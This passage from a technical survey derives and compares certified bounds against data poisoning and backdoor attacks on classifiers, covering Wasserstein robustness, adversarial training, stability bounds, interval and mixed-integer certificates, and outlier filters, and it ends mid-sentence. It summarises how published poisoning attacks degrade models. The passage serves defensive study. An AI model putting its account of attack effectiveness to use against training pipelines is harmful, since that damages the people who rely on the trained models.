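*Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) examines when this upper bound is exact. With 100 examples and ρ = 0.1, the worst distribution may leave 99 examples unchanged and move one by 10. If the loss on that example rises by L per unit throughout the move, the average loss rises by exactly 0.1L. If the data have natural limits, as pixels do, such a move may be impossible, in which case the penalty is stricter than necessary.

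For regression models, Farokhi finds that L(θ) is the dual norm of θ, the most that θ·x can change when x moves by one unit. The penalty is the sum of the absolute weights if the attacker can change every feature by a small amount, or the ordinary length of θ if the limit is on straight-line distance. One formula in the paper has the norm squared, but the Lipschitz constant is the norm itself.

The result for linear regression does not account for label changes. The squared-error loss ½(y − θ·x)² depends on both x and y, but the dual-norm penalty covers only changes to x. At θ = 0 the penalty is zero, so the bound would allow no difference between the clean and poisoned losses. But if the attacker changes every label from 1 to 0, θ = 0 has a poisoned loss of 0 and a clean loss of 0.5. The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot change labels or the bound includes an extra term for label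 changes. Even when only x changes, the squared error has a finite Lipschitz constant only if the errors are capped.

The paper also uses β for two unrelated quantities, the share of poison and the probability that the sampling bound fails. Taken literally, this means the guarantee for a training set with 20% poison may fail 20% of the time. A separate symbol for the failure probability fixes this. A more serious problem is that ρ depends on W(Q, P), the distance between two distributions that the defender can't observe separately. So the defender has to guess ρ or tune it like any other regularisation strength, and the guarantee holds only if the chosen value is large enough.

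Farokhi tested the method on records of wine quality, Boston house prices and adults' incomes, after corrupting some of the data at random. Random corruption is closer to accidental error than to an attack.

Evidence from optimised attacks is mixed. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) found that the ordinary squared penalty dampened attacks on logistic regression when its strength was chosen with the attack in mind. The paper argues that earlier tests, which kept the strength fixed, made learners look too fragile. But in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang attacked a spam classifier protected by an outlier filter, and its test error generally rose as they increased λ. Both results are compatible with the transfer argument,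 because a stronger penalty reduces L but can also raise the poisoned loss, and the bound depends on both.

### The worst loss near each altered example

If no example has moved by more than δ, the defender can avoid the Wasserstein average altogether. For each altered example, take the highest loss that θ has at any point within δ, keeping the label fixed. The average of these is the worst-case loss. Tao and colleagues proved that, for any model,

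clean loss ≤ worst-case loss on the altered data

The proof is that if an altered copy lies within δ of its original, the original also lies within δ of the copy, so its loss can't exceed the maximum loss within δ of the copy. Tao and colleagues state this for whole distributions, using a version of the Wasserstein distance that measures the largest move instead of the average and counts a changed label as an infinite move.

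A small Lipschitz constant L is one way to limit the worst-case loss, though the theorem doesn't require the loss to be Lipschitz. Within δ of an altered example, the loss is at most Lδ higher than at the example itself. With L = 2, δ = 0.1 and a poisoned loss of 0.05, the worst-case loss is at most 0.25, the same bound as before. Only the slope near the altered examples matters here, so orthogonal layers, which limit the slope of a network's scores everywhere, are a stronger restriction than the theorem needs.

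Adversarial training is a more common way to reduce the worst-case loss. At each step, the learner searches for the change within δ that most increases the loss on each example, then updates θ to lower the loss on the changed examples. Training on the attacker's fixed changes doesn't reduce the worst-case loss in this way, since the model only has to fit one point in each neighbourhood. But the learner's search can miss the worst change, so the loss it finds may be too low to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Tao and colleagues suggest certified training methods for a stronger guarantee.

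They tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with δ = 8/255. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 reached 94.6% accuracy on clean data and between 9% and 61% on the altered sets. Adversarial training with the same δ gave 83–87% on the altered sets and 85.2% on clean data. Adding random noise during training barely helped against most of the attacks. One attack, which added the same random pattern to every image in a class, reduced the ordinarily trained network to 10.1%, apparently because the network learned the patterns instead of the content of the images.

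The guarantee no longer holds if the defender's δ is smaller than the attacker's, and it becomes looser if the defender's δ is larger. In practice, a smaller δ was often enough. When the attacker could move each image by a straight-line distance of 0.5, the defender's δ that worked best was about 0.1 for the random patterns and 0.25 to 0.4 for the other attacks tested, so these attacks were evidently not the worst that the attacker's δ allowed.

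The defender must also choose a distance that fits the alteration. Tao and colleagues trained networks on a data set that stacks a handwritten digit on top of a photo of a car or truck. Ordinary networks learn the digit and ignore the photo, so their accuracy drops to about 49% when the digits are random. Adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel hardly helped. When the training instead allowed any change to the digit but none to the photo, accuracy with random digits rose to about 90%. This worked because the researchers knew which half of the image was misleading.

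### Attacks against adversarial training

A model with low clean loss can still be vulnerable to an evasion attack. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) exploited this in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* by making the weak features look more useful rather than misleading.

In the two-class model above, the attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.02 toward the correct class, raising its average from 0.01 to 0.03. Adversarial training with δ = 0.02 applies a shift in the opposite direction, but this only lowers the average to 0.01, so the learner still relies on the feature. In clean data the average is 0.01 to begin with, so a test-time shift of 0.02 lowers it to −0.01, and the feature then indicates the wrong class.

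On CIFAR-10, this attack lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of evasion attacks, from 47.0% to 35.4%. The network's clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would think the altered data had helped.

The 2021 theorem still holds, because it concerns the loss on unchanged test inputs. To cover evasion as well, the defender has to allow for a distance of 2δ, because a clean example changed by δ at test time can be that far from its altered training copy. Tao and colleagues proved in 2022 that training with a budget of 2δ is always sufficient if it achieves a low worst-case loss. The Lipschitz bound becomes poisoned loss + 2Lδ. In their experiments, a budget of 14/255 was best against changes of 8/255. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.0%.

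Other attacks reduce clean accuracy even when the defender's budget matches the attacker's. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), researchers had generally believed that such poison could hardly harm an adversarially trained model. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenged this in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* with EntF, an attack that alters images so that different classes have overlapping features. With both budgets at 8/255, EntF reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.3 percentage points, as much as discarding 83% of the training data.

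Zhu and colleagues compared attacks at several defence budgets. The table gives percent accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for attacks that changed each training pixel by up to 8/255. SEM is an earlier attack designed to work even against adversarial training.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial, 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5 | 92.0 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
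| Fowl and colleagues' attack | 11.2 | 22.5 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| SEM | 14.8 | 19.4 | 29.8 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| EntF | 92.0 | 81.4 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| MI-UE | 10.0 | 17.4 | 31.8 | 45.6 | 70.6 |

Against most of the ten attacks tested, adversarial training with a matched budget restored nearly all the accuracy it achieves on clean data. The exceptions were EntF and MI-UE. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a similar result for another attack. Adversarial training reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original data, though adversarial training itself may account for some of that gap.

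These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a low clean loss only if the learner achieves a low worst-case loss on the altered data. An attacker can prevent that by moving the classes so close together that their neighbourhoods overlap. The bound then still holds but is too high to be useful. The theorem also does not cover the gap between training loss and test loss, which altered data may widen.

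### Changed labels and distant examples

In the 2021 theorem, a single flipped label puts the clean data outside the ball, whatever δ is. A defender can account for flips separately if the scores are bounded. For example, if every score lies between −3 and 3, restoring one label raises that example's hinge loss by at most 4. If the attacker flipped 3% of the labels, this adds at most 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 to the clean loss.

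The bound also grows with the distance the examples move. In the earlier case, 3% of the examples moved by 10 and the bound was 0.65. If they had moved by 1,000, it would be 60.05. Much of this increase comes from how the Wasserstein distance counts movement, and a simpler calculation gives a better result. Hinge loss is never negative and is at least 1 on a misclassified example. So if the average hinge loss on the altered set is 0.05, the model can misclassify at most 5% of the full set among the examples the attacker left alone. Even if it gets the originals of all the moved examples wrong, its error on the clean set is at most 5% + 3% = 8%, however far the attacker moved them.

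The learner may not achieve such a low poisoned loss. A distant example with the wrong label can have a very large loss, and a learner that minimises the average may fit many clean examples badly to reduce it. The defender would then see a high loss and have no useful guarantee on the clean loss. A filter that removes outliers can limit this if it removes the right examples.

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) allows an attacker to corrupt a small share of the data arbitrarily and move the rest by a limited average distance. For the hinge loss, the calculation above extends to this attack. If the attacker replaces 3% of the examples and moves the others by 0.1, a model with L = 2 and a poisoned loss of 0.05 misclassifies at most 5% + 20% + 3% = 28% of the clean set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises the 2023 formulation because,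 for the average-distance version used here, it can't express even the basic task of estimating a mean from contaminated data. The 2025 paper instead treats training-set contamination separately from a shift in the test data.

### What a small L costs

A classifier can't have an arbitrarily small Lipschitz constant L and still fit the data. For two examples with opposite labels a distance D apart to have no hinge loss, the score must be at most −1 at one and at least +1 at the other, so L must be at least 2/D. If two examples with opposite labels are closer than 2/L, some loss remains.

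In the two-class model, a defender who ignores the weak features loses 13.6 points of accuracy on clean data, even if nobody attacks. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 reduced clean accuracy by 9.4 points.

Some defences without such a guarantee did better in the same experiments. One, AVA, gave accuracies of 85–89% against all eight attacks it was tested on, including 86.2% against MI-UE, and 89.2% on clean data. JPEG compression of the images also restored accuracy to over 80%, but reduced accuracy on clean data to about 83%. Neither result rules out an attack designed to survive that defence.

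### From the training set to new data

The pairing argument bounds the loss on the clean versions of the training examples. A user cares about the loss on new examples, so the defender also has to bound the difference between these two losses.

Farokhi's ζ does this, but it shrinks only as n^(−1/p), where p is the number of dimensions of the data. With ten dimensions, halving ζ takes about a thousand times as many examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at that dimension, increasing n from 1 to 50,000 reduces n^(−1/p) by less than half a percent. So the guarantee is of little practical use for images, even if ρ otherwise fully accounts for the poison.

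A defender can instead use a generalisation bound, which limits the difference between training loss and expected test loss for every θ in a restricted class at once. If the attacker altered the examples only after they were collected, the clean originals are still a random sample, so the bound applies to their loss under whichever θ in the class the learner returns, even though the attacker influenced that choice. The restriction on θ has to be strong enough to make the bound small, which usually reduces accuracy further. Tao and colleagues list a bound of this kind for adversarial training as future work.

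## How far poisoned examples can move the learned parameters

A bound on the average clean loss still allows a targeted attack to flip one chosen prediction. To protect individual predictions, a defender has to bound the training sensitivity, which is how far θ, and with it the score of a particular test input, can move when the attacker changes k of the n examples. For convex losses with a penalty on large parameters, a short proof gives such a bound. For deep networks, the same reasoning gives bounds too large to be useful, so researchers have instead tried to compute every θ that training could reach.

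### The bound for convex losses

Let F be the training objective on the clean data, the average loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², and let θ̂ be its minimizer. The attacker replaces k examples, which changes the objective to F′ and the minimizer to θ̂′. Suppose the loss is convex in θ and its gradient with respect to θ has norm at most G for every example, including any the attacker might insert. Then G is also a Lipschitz constant for the loss as a function of θ, with the example held fixed.

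The gradient of F is zero at θ̂. F′ differs from F in k terms, each with weight 1/n. At worst, replacing one example swaps a gradient of norm G for one of the same norm in the opposite direction, which changes the average by 2G/n. The gradient of F′ at θ̂ therefore has norm at most 2kG/n.

The penalty makes F′ a bowl whose gradient grows by at least λ for every unit of distance from the lowest point. If θ̂ lies a distance D from θ̂′, the gradient of F′ at θ̂ has norm at least λD. Since that norm is at most 2kG/n,

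‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖ ≤ 2kG/(λn)

The hinge loss has no gradient at its kink, but the proof still works if we use any slope between those on either side instead.

Now take a linear model with score θ·x, trained with the hinge loss. The gradient for an example is −yx when its margin is below 1 and zero when it is above, so if no input has a norm above R, then G = R. A test input's score changes by at most R times the change in θ, which is

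2kR²/(λn)

With n = 10,000, k = 10, R = 1 and λ = 0.01, no score can move by more than 0.2. The bound is symmetric, so a defender who has only the poisoned model can use it. If that model gives a message a score of 0.3, a model trained on the clean data would give it at least 0.1 and therefore the same label. The bound holds for any ten replacements, with any labels, even if the defender doesn't know which examples were replaced.

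The defender has to enforce the norm bound R. In a linear spam filter that represents each word in an email with a 1, an email containing the 98,568-word dictionary used against SpamBayes has a norm of 314, while an email with 200 different words has a norm of about 14. Dividing each email's feature vector by its norm gives R = 1 and reduces the value of each word in the dictionary email from 1 to 1/314.

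The penalty also has to cover every parameter, and a standard SVM leaves out b. Suppose every input is zero, so that the score is just b, and 5,001 of 10,001 labels are +1. The hinge loss is lowest at b = 1, but if the attacker flips one positive label, the minimum moves to b = −1. The formula would give a bound of zero here, because R is zero. With classes this evenly balanced, one flipped label moves b by 2 however large the training set is.

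One remedy is to treat b as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, and to penalise it like the other weights. This replaces R² with R² + 1. With λ = 0.01, the flip then moves the best b in the example from about 0.01 to about −0.01. This change of 0.02 is exactly what the bound allows, so no smaller bound holds without further assumptions.

Doubling λ in this example halves the movement of b, but it also halves the score, so the flipped label still changes the prediction. A stronger penalty protects a prediction only if its score shrinks more slowly than the bound. This may partly explain why raising λ weakened some optimised attacks and not others.

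### Algorithmic stability

Bounds of this kind come from research on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on new data. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a learner as uniformly stable if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any example by at most some small β. Such a learner can't have fitted single examples closely, so its training error is a fair guide to its test error.

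For a loss with slope at most 1 in the score and a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem gives β = R²/(λn). Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so the bound doubles to 2R²/(λn). If an attacker replaces k examples one after another, the total is again 2kR²/(λn). Bousquet and Elisseeff left the bias term b out of the SVM and described how to include it as an open question.

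Stability bounds were developed for random samples, but uniform stability also applies to attackers because its definition covers the worst training set and the worst test input. Weaker kinds of stability limit only the average change, so they are no defence against a targeted attack. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each test input the label of the closest training example. With n training examples, removing one at random changes the prediction on a random test input with probability at most 1/n. But an attacker who knows the target can flip its prediction by placing a single mislabelled example right next to it.

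Like other Lipschitz arguments, uniform stability has to be applied to the score or a continuous loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the stability constant β is 1 for any learner whose predicted labels depend on its training data.

### Poisons that stay close to the originals

The bound 2kG/(λn) lets the attacker replace examples outright. If the attacker can move each one only by δ, a better bound is possible, provided that the gradient with respect to θ is itself Lipschitz in the example. Suppose moving x by one unit, with θ and the label fixed, changes the gradient by at most B. The k altered examples then change the average gradient by at most kBδ/n, and the rest of the proof gives

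‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖ ≤ kBδ/(λn)

The hinge loss doesn't satisfy this condition. An example with label +1 and a score of 1.001 has a gradient of zero. A tiny move that lowers its score to 0.999 changes the gradient to −x, which may have length R. The change in the gradient divided by the size of the move has no upper limit.

The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), is smooth. Its gradient is −y s x, where s = 1/(1 + exp(y θ·x)) lies between 0 and 1. Moving x by a distance d changes s by at most ‖θ‖d/4, because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4 in absolute value. Combined with the change in x itself, this changes the gradient by at most Bd, where B = 1 + R‖θ‖/4. The defender can compute B from the norm of the θ that training returned, since the proof works from either solution.

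If R = 1 and ‖θ‖ = 4, then B = 2. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01 as before, an attacker who moves ten examples by 0.1 each can move θ by at most 0.02, a tenth of the 0.2 that replacing them would allow. If the attacker moves all 10,000 examples by 0.1, the bound rises to 20, five times the length of θ. To bring the bound back to 0.2, the defender would have to assume that no example moved by more than 0.001. None of these figures covers label flips, because changing a label reverses the gradient.

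The SVM's weights can't jump either, despite the kink, but the guarantee is weaker. The hinge loss is Lipschitz in x with constant ‖θ‖, so the alterations change the training objective at any θ by at most kδ‖θ‖/n. Without a penalty, even a tiny change of this kind could make the learner switch to a very different θ. With the penalty, the objective at a distance D from its lowest point is at least λD²/2 higher. If λ = 0.01, any θ whose objective is within 0.001 of the minimum must lie within 0.45 of the best one. The same reasoning gives

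‖θ̂′ − θ̂‖ ≤ √(kδ(‖θ̂‖ + ‖θ̂′‖)/(λn))

For weights of norm 4 and moves of 0.001 to every example, the bound is about 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the logistic loss. The bound scales with the square root of δ, so making δ a hundred times smaller makes the bound only ten times smaller.

Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, assume the same Lipschitz condition on the gradient for neural networks. They note that it holds for smooth losses combined with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, so networks that use it need separate treatment.

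### The 2012 attack

Biggio and colleagues trained their SVMs with C = 1 on 100 images, so λ = 1/(Cn) = 0.01, the same as in the example where ten poisons could move a score by at most 0.2. Yet a single added image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. This is consistent with the bound, because n was a hundred times smaller and the input vectors had much larger norms.

In the form that the SVM minimises, ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the losses, an added example x_c contributes one term with a gradient of at most C‖x_c‖. The penalty makes the gradient grow by at least 1 per unit of distance. So w moves by at most C‖x_c‖, and the score of a test image x by at most

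C‖x_c‖‖x‖

The pixels run from 0 to 1. If a tenth of a digit's 784 pixels are fully white and the rest are black, its norm is about 8.9. For two such images the bound is about 78, compared with a target margin of 1. The attacker can also brighten an image, up to a norm of 28 when every pixel is white. The bound assumes a penalty on b, which the attacked SVM didn't have, so it wasn't guaranteed to hold.

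A bound of 78 leaves the damage possible but doesn't predict it. To get a useful bound, the defender could scale every image to norm 1 and keep C = 1, so that one poison could move a score by at most 1. For images of norm 8.9, this is the same as training on the originals with C = 1/78. That penalty is much stronger, so the clean scores would also be smaller. The other option is to use more data. With 10,000 images and λ still at 0.01, C would be 0.01 and the bound for the original images would be 0.78.

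### Stochastic gradient descent

All these bounds concern the exact minimum of the training objective, which a learner may never reach. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proves stability for stochastic gradient descent, which updates θ on one example at a time. The proof compares two runs that start from the same θ and take the examples in the same order, on training sets that differ in one example.

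When both runs use the same example, a gradient step on a convex loss doesn't increase the distance between them, as long as the step size α is at most 2/M, where M is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient with respect to θ. When the examples differ, each run moves by at most αG, so the distance grows by at most 2αG. If an attacker replaces ten examples and training makes five passes over the data with α = 0.01 and G = 1, the runs use different examples in 50 steps and end up at most 50 × 0.02 = 1 apart.

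This bound doesn't require a penalty. Stopping training early limits the attacker's influence because each poisoned example can move θ only a few times. Hardt and colleagues found that with a penalty, the expected distance levels off at a value of the same form as the bound for the exact minimum, however long training continues. They also point out that gradient clipping, the common practice of shortening any gradient above a set length, limits G directly. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) studies learners whose steps also include part of the previous step.

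Neural networks have non-convex losses, so even a step on the same example can move two runs further apart, multiplying the distance between their parameters by up to 1 + αM. If αM is 0.01, 50,000 steps can multiply an early difference by up to 1.01^50,000, a number with more than 200 digits.

Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by making the step size at step t proportional to 1/t. Training usually takes many steps before it first uses the changed example, and by then the steps are small. But the resulting bound is still of little use against poisoning. For example, with n = 50,000, 100 passes over the data, G = M = 10, a step size of 0.1/t and a loss between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees only that replacing one example changes the expected loss on a test input by at most 0.4. With three replaced examples, the bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. Few people would train a network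 with this step size anyway, because it falls to 0.0001 after the first thousand of five million steps.

A large enough penalty would restore convexity, since λ offsets M. But for a deep network, λ would have to be so large that the data would have little influence on the learned parameters.

Adversarial training adds a further term to the bound. In the convex analysis by Wang and colleagues, two runs can drift apart by up to 2αBδ at every step, even on the same clean example, because the search for the worst change within δ may find a different change for each θ. With α = 0.01, B = 2 and δ = 0.03, this term reaches 60 over 50,000 steps, whereas the ten replaced examples contributed 1. Adversarial training therefore has a weaker known guarantee against a few replaced images, although it restored most of the accuracy lost to small changes in every image.

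Better mathematics can't remove the problem entirely, because some of the sensitivity is real. Twenty altered images among 50,000 were enough for the *Checkerboard* backdoor, and the changes were hard to see. Any correct bound for a network trained that way must be large enough to allow for this sensitivity.

### An interval for every parameter

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents abstract gradient training, a method that, unlike a single worst-case constant, accounts for the actual data and the path that training follows. The method runs alongside ordinary training and keeps an interval for each parameter. After every update, the intervals contain all the values that the parameters could have reached under any allowed poisoning.

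A model with one parameter, θ, can show how a poisoned example moves the learned parameters. Let the score be θx and the loss ½(θx − y)², so the gradient is (θx − y)x. The training set has four examples, all with x = 1 and with labels 2, 2, 3 and 3. Each gradient step uses all four examples, with a step size of 0.5. The attacker may change one label by up to 1.

Training starts at θ = 0, where the average gradient on clean data is −2.5. Changing one label by up to 1 changes the average by up to 0.25, so the gradient lies between −2.75 and −2.25. After the update, θ is in [1.125, 1.375].

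In the second step the gradient also depends on where θ is. The clean average is θ − 2.5, which runs from −1.375 to −1.125 over the interval, and the poison widens this to [−1.625, −0.875]. To be safe, the method pairs the lowest θ with the gradient that raises it least, and the highest θ with the gradient that raises it most:

lower end: 1.125 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 1.5625

upper end: 1.375 + 0.5 × 1.625 = 2.1875

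The interval is valid but wider than necessary. The gradient is smallest in magnitude when θ is high, so that gradient can't occur together with the lowest θ. A calculation that accounts for this gives [1.6875, 2.0625]. After ten steps, the method's interval is about 28 wide, while the true range is about 0.5 wide.

In a neural network, the method carries intervals forward through the layers to bound the scores and then backward to bound each example's gradient. For each parameter, it assumes the attacker picks the k examples that could push that parameter furthest. These examples usually differ between parameters, which makes the bounds even looser. If the attacker can insert any example, the learner has to clip each gradient, since otherwise one example could move θ without limit.

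Finally, the defender computes the lowest and highest score of each class over all θ in the intervals. If the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class, no allowed poisoning can change the prediction. For a backdoor, the defender also lets the test input vary by up to the size of the trigger.

### What the intervals certify

The poisoning budget k in this method limits the number of poisoned examples in each batch, not in the whole training set. With k = 100, an attacker may poison 100 examples in every batch, which adds up to a large total when there are many batches. However, the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who poisons 200 examples in a single batch.

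Sosnin and colleagues tested networks on about two million records of household electricity use, in batches of 10,000 with a single pass over the data. Their basic network had one hidden layer of 50 units. Making it wider or deeper loosened the bounds, as did larger steps. Larger batches tightened them, because the same number of poisoned examples was a smaller share of each update.

The handwritten digit classifier used 32 summary features instead of pixels and trained on all 60,000 images at once for three passes, for a total of three updates. For small numbers of flipped labels, it certified more test images than an earlier random-noise method for linear models. It never did better than a vote among 3,000 separately trained models.

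The larger networks had already learned from data assumed to be clean, and the attacker could poison only the data for fine-tuning their last layers. One network, with two convolutional layers, had learned to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans. Fine-tuning added a rare disease, drusen, which made up 3,000 of the 6,000 images in each batch. If the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch, a fifth of the drusen images, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. Beyond that point, the defender has no guarantee that using the new data is better than ignoring it.

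Backdoors add the test-time problem to the training-time one. Even with no poison in the training data, a test-time change of 0.009 per pixel reduced the same network's certified accuracy to below 50%.

Label flips widen the bounds on the learned parameters more than small changes to the inputs do. In a network with 128 hidden units, trained on points in the plane, allowing five label flips per batch gave bounds about as wide as allowing slight changes to the coordinates of 200 examples. A flip can change the gradient by a large amount, while a small limit δ on the input change keeps each altered example's gradient in a narrow interval.

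It's hard to say how much of the intervals' remaining width an attack could actually reach. When Sosnin and colleagues ran simple attacks on the electricity network, the poisoned parameters stayed close to the clean ones, far inside the intervals. Stronger attacks might have moved them further, but the intervals also include combinations of parameters that no training set could produce. The bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth, and they are especially loose for the usual loss with many classes.

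The extra computation is modest in most cases. An update took 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12 on the electricity data, and 53 seconds instead of 42 for a steering network. The retinal network was an exception, where an update took 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10.

### Exact certificates for small models

In the four-example problem, the intervals grew because the method treated the θ in the gradient as separate from the θ that the update changes, although they are the same. The mixed-integer programs that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2026 keep the two equal by expressing every training step as equations over the same variables.

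Some variables in the equations can only be 0 or 1. One per training example indicates whether the attacker has altered that example. Others indicate whether an example's hinge loss is active at a given step, or whether a ReLU unit is on. The solver fixes some of these variables, computes a bound on the damage still possible, and discards the branch if the bound is below the damage of an attack already found. It also needs limits on every intermediate quantity before it starts. Interval methods such as abstract gradient training can supply these limits, and tighter limits reduce the search.

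The formulation covers ReLU networks, but the experiments used only linear models. The table lists the set-ups of these experiments alongside the main tests of the interval method.

| Method | Data | What training sets | Attacker's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 60,000 digits | classifier on 32 features | flipped labels | fewer certified images than a vote of 3,000 models |
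| Intervals | retinal scans, batches of 6,000 | last layers | about 500 images per batch, 0.02 per pixel | certified accuracy no better than before fine-tuning |
| Intervals | retinal scans, batches of 6,000 | last layers | about 600 flipped labels per batch | the same |
| Intervals | video frames for steering, batches of 10,000 | last layers | 300 steering angles per batch, each changed by up to 0.01 | bound on the error, which worsens as the budget grows |
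| Exact | 80 iris flowers, 4 features | linear classifier | 8 examples replaced | tighter limits and a search for attacks sped up the proof |
| Exact | 320 diabetes patients, 10 features | linear regression | 50 target values, each changed by up to 0.5 | worst attack makes the training loss oscillate |
| Exact | 100 points in two crescents, 9 features | linear classifier | flipped labels | exact worst case up to 5 flips, valid bound beyond |

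On these small problems, the interval methods certified no test accuracy. The iris classifier trained in batches of 20, so a single poisoned example made up 5% of an update, compared with 0.01% for a batch of 10,000. The exact method's bounds are never worse than those of the interval methods, even when the solver runs out of time.

In the diabetes result, the attacker wanted a high loss throughout training, and the best way to get it was to alter the target values so that successive updates kept overshooting. An attack designed to reach a good final θ might miss this strategy.

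Each certificate holds for one random seed. Sosnin and colleagues fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and the attacker knows both. A defender who retrains with another seed has to compute the certificate again.

### Very wide networks

Another approach recovers the convex problem by making the network wider. As the layers widen, each parameter needs to move less during training, and in the limit of infinite width the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed set of features. The neural tangent kernel measures how similarly such a network treats two inputs. It is the dot product of the score's gradients with respect to θ at the two inputs, averaged over the random starting values of θ. The kernel value is high if the same changes in θ would raise both scores.

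In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues use the known result that an infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer gives the same predictions as an SVM with the network's neural tangent kernel and no constant term b. The network's score is therefore unique, whatever the starting values, and the SVM's optimality conditions can be used instead of tracking the network through training.

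Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem also covers kernels, which gives such a network a score bound of 2kκ²/(λn), where κ² is the largest kernel value of any input with itself. Gosch and colleagues get tighter results for each test input by searching over the possible poisoned examples. When the attacker moves an input by at most δ, every kernel value involving that input stays within an interval that they can compute, and they let the solver choose any values inside these intervals. Some choices correspond to no real input, so the method may fail to certify a safe prediction, but it never certifies an unsafe one. The same calculation covers backdoors when the attacker may also alter the test input.

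Flipped labels leave the kernel unchanged, so no such approximation is necessary. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* finds the true worst case for the infinitely wide network. It also calculates how many test predictions a single set of flips can change. Certifying each prediction separately allows different flips for each one, but a real attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for all of them. For most of the network designs tested, the joint calculation showed that worst-case accuracy stopped falling over a middle range of budgets, a pattern that known attacks hadn't revealed.

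Both papers focus on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as the members of a club, partly from the nodes they are connected to. The mixed-integer program grows with the number of labelled examples, and in these problems only a few nodes have labels, so a single label can matter a great deal. In a small friendship network often used for testing, flipping one label halved the accuracy of a standard graph neural network. Replacing its ReLU units with the identity function, which leaves values unchanged, made it considerably more robust.

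Real networks have finite width, so their scores can differ from the SVM's. If the narrowest layer has h units, the difference is at most a network-dependent constant times (ln h)/√h, with a probability that approaches 1 as h grows. Increasing h from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers (ln h)/√h only from 0.22 to 0.09. A certificate for the SVM applies to the real network only where the SVM's worst-case margin is larger than the difference in scores.

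## Removing outliers to limit what a poison can do

The bound on how far k poisons can move the learned parameters holds only if no input has a norm above R. Without that limit, a single poison can sometimes do unlimited damage. Similarly, poisons placed further out would have moved the 1-Lipschitz classifier's threshold further. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* points out that an attacker who can place examples anywhere therefore needs very few.

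A defender can shrink long inputs, as with the dictionary email, or discard them. Discarding suspicious examples before training is called data sanitisation. The attacker can then use only poisons that pass the filter, which limits how large the poisons can be.

### The sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters for two-class data. Write μ_y for the centre of class y, the average of its inputs, and μ_−y for the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps an example (x, y) if

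‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

and the slab filter keeps it if

|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y

The slab filter measures only how far x lies from its class centre along the line joining the two centres. The defender chooses the thresholds r_y and s_y, for instance so that the filter removes 30% of the data.

In the toy spam filter, the centres are 2 marks for ham and 8 for spam. With a radius of 2, a message labelled spam is kept if it has between 6 and 10 marks. One poison that is kept can then raise the averaging learner's threshold from 5 to at most 5.25, whereas the message with 24 marks had raised it to 7.

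The sphere filter becomes weak when there are many features. Suppose the two class centres are 2 apart and the inputs also have 10,000 irrelevant features, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical clean example then lies about 10 from its centre, so the radius must be about 10 too. This lets an attacker place a poison on the line through the two centres, about 8 past the centre of the opposite class. The slab filter would reject that poison, because clean examples vary very little along this line.

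### A bound that covers every surviving poison

Let ε be the number of poisons divided by the number n of clean examples, so 30% poison means 30 poisons for every 100 clean examples. The attacker knows the clean data, the learner and the filter. Since a loss is never negative, adding the poisons' losses can only increase the total:

(1/n) Σ ℓ over clean ≤ (1/n) [Σ ℓ over clean + Σ ℓ over surviving poison]

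The learner picks the θ that minimises the right-hand side, subject to an upper limit on ‖θ‖. The clean loss can't exceed M, the highest value to which the attacker can push this minimum.

In this game the attacker moves first and the learner responds. Steinhardt and colleagues swap the order. If the learner has to commit to θ first, the attacker can only do better, so the new value is at least M. It is also much easier to compute. With θ fixed, each poison adds its own loss regardless of where the others are, so the attacker does best by putting all of them at the single surviving point with the highest loss. This gives

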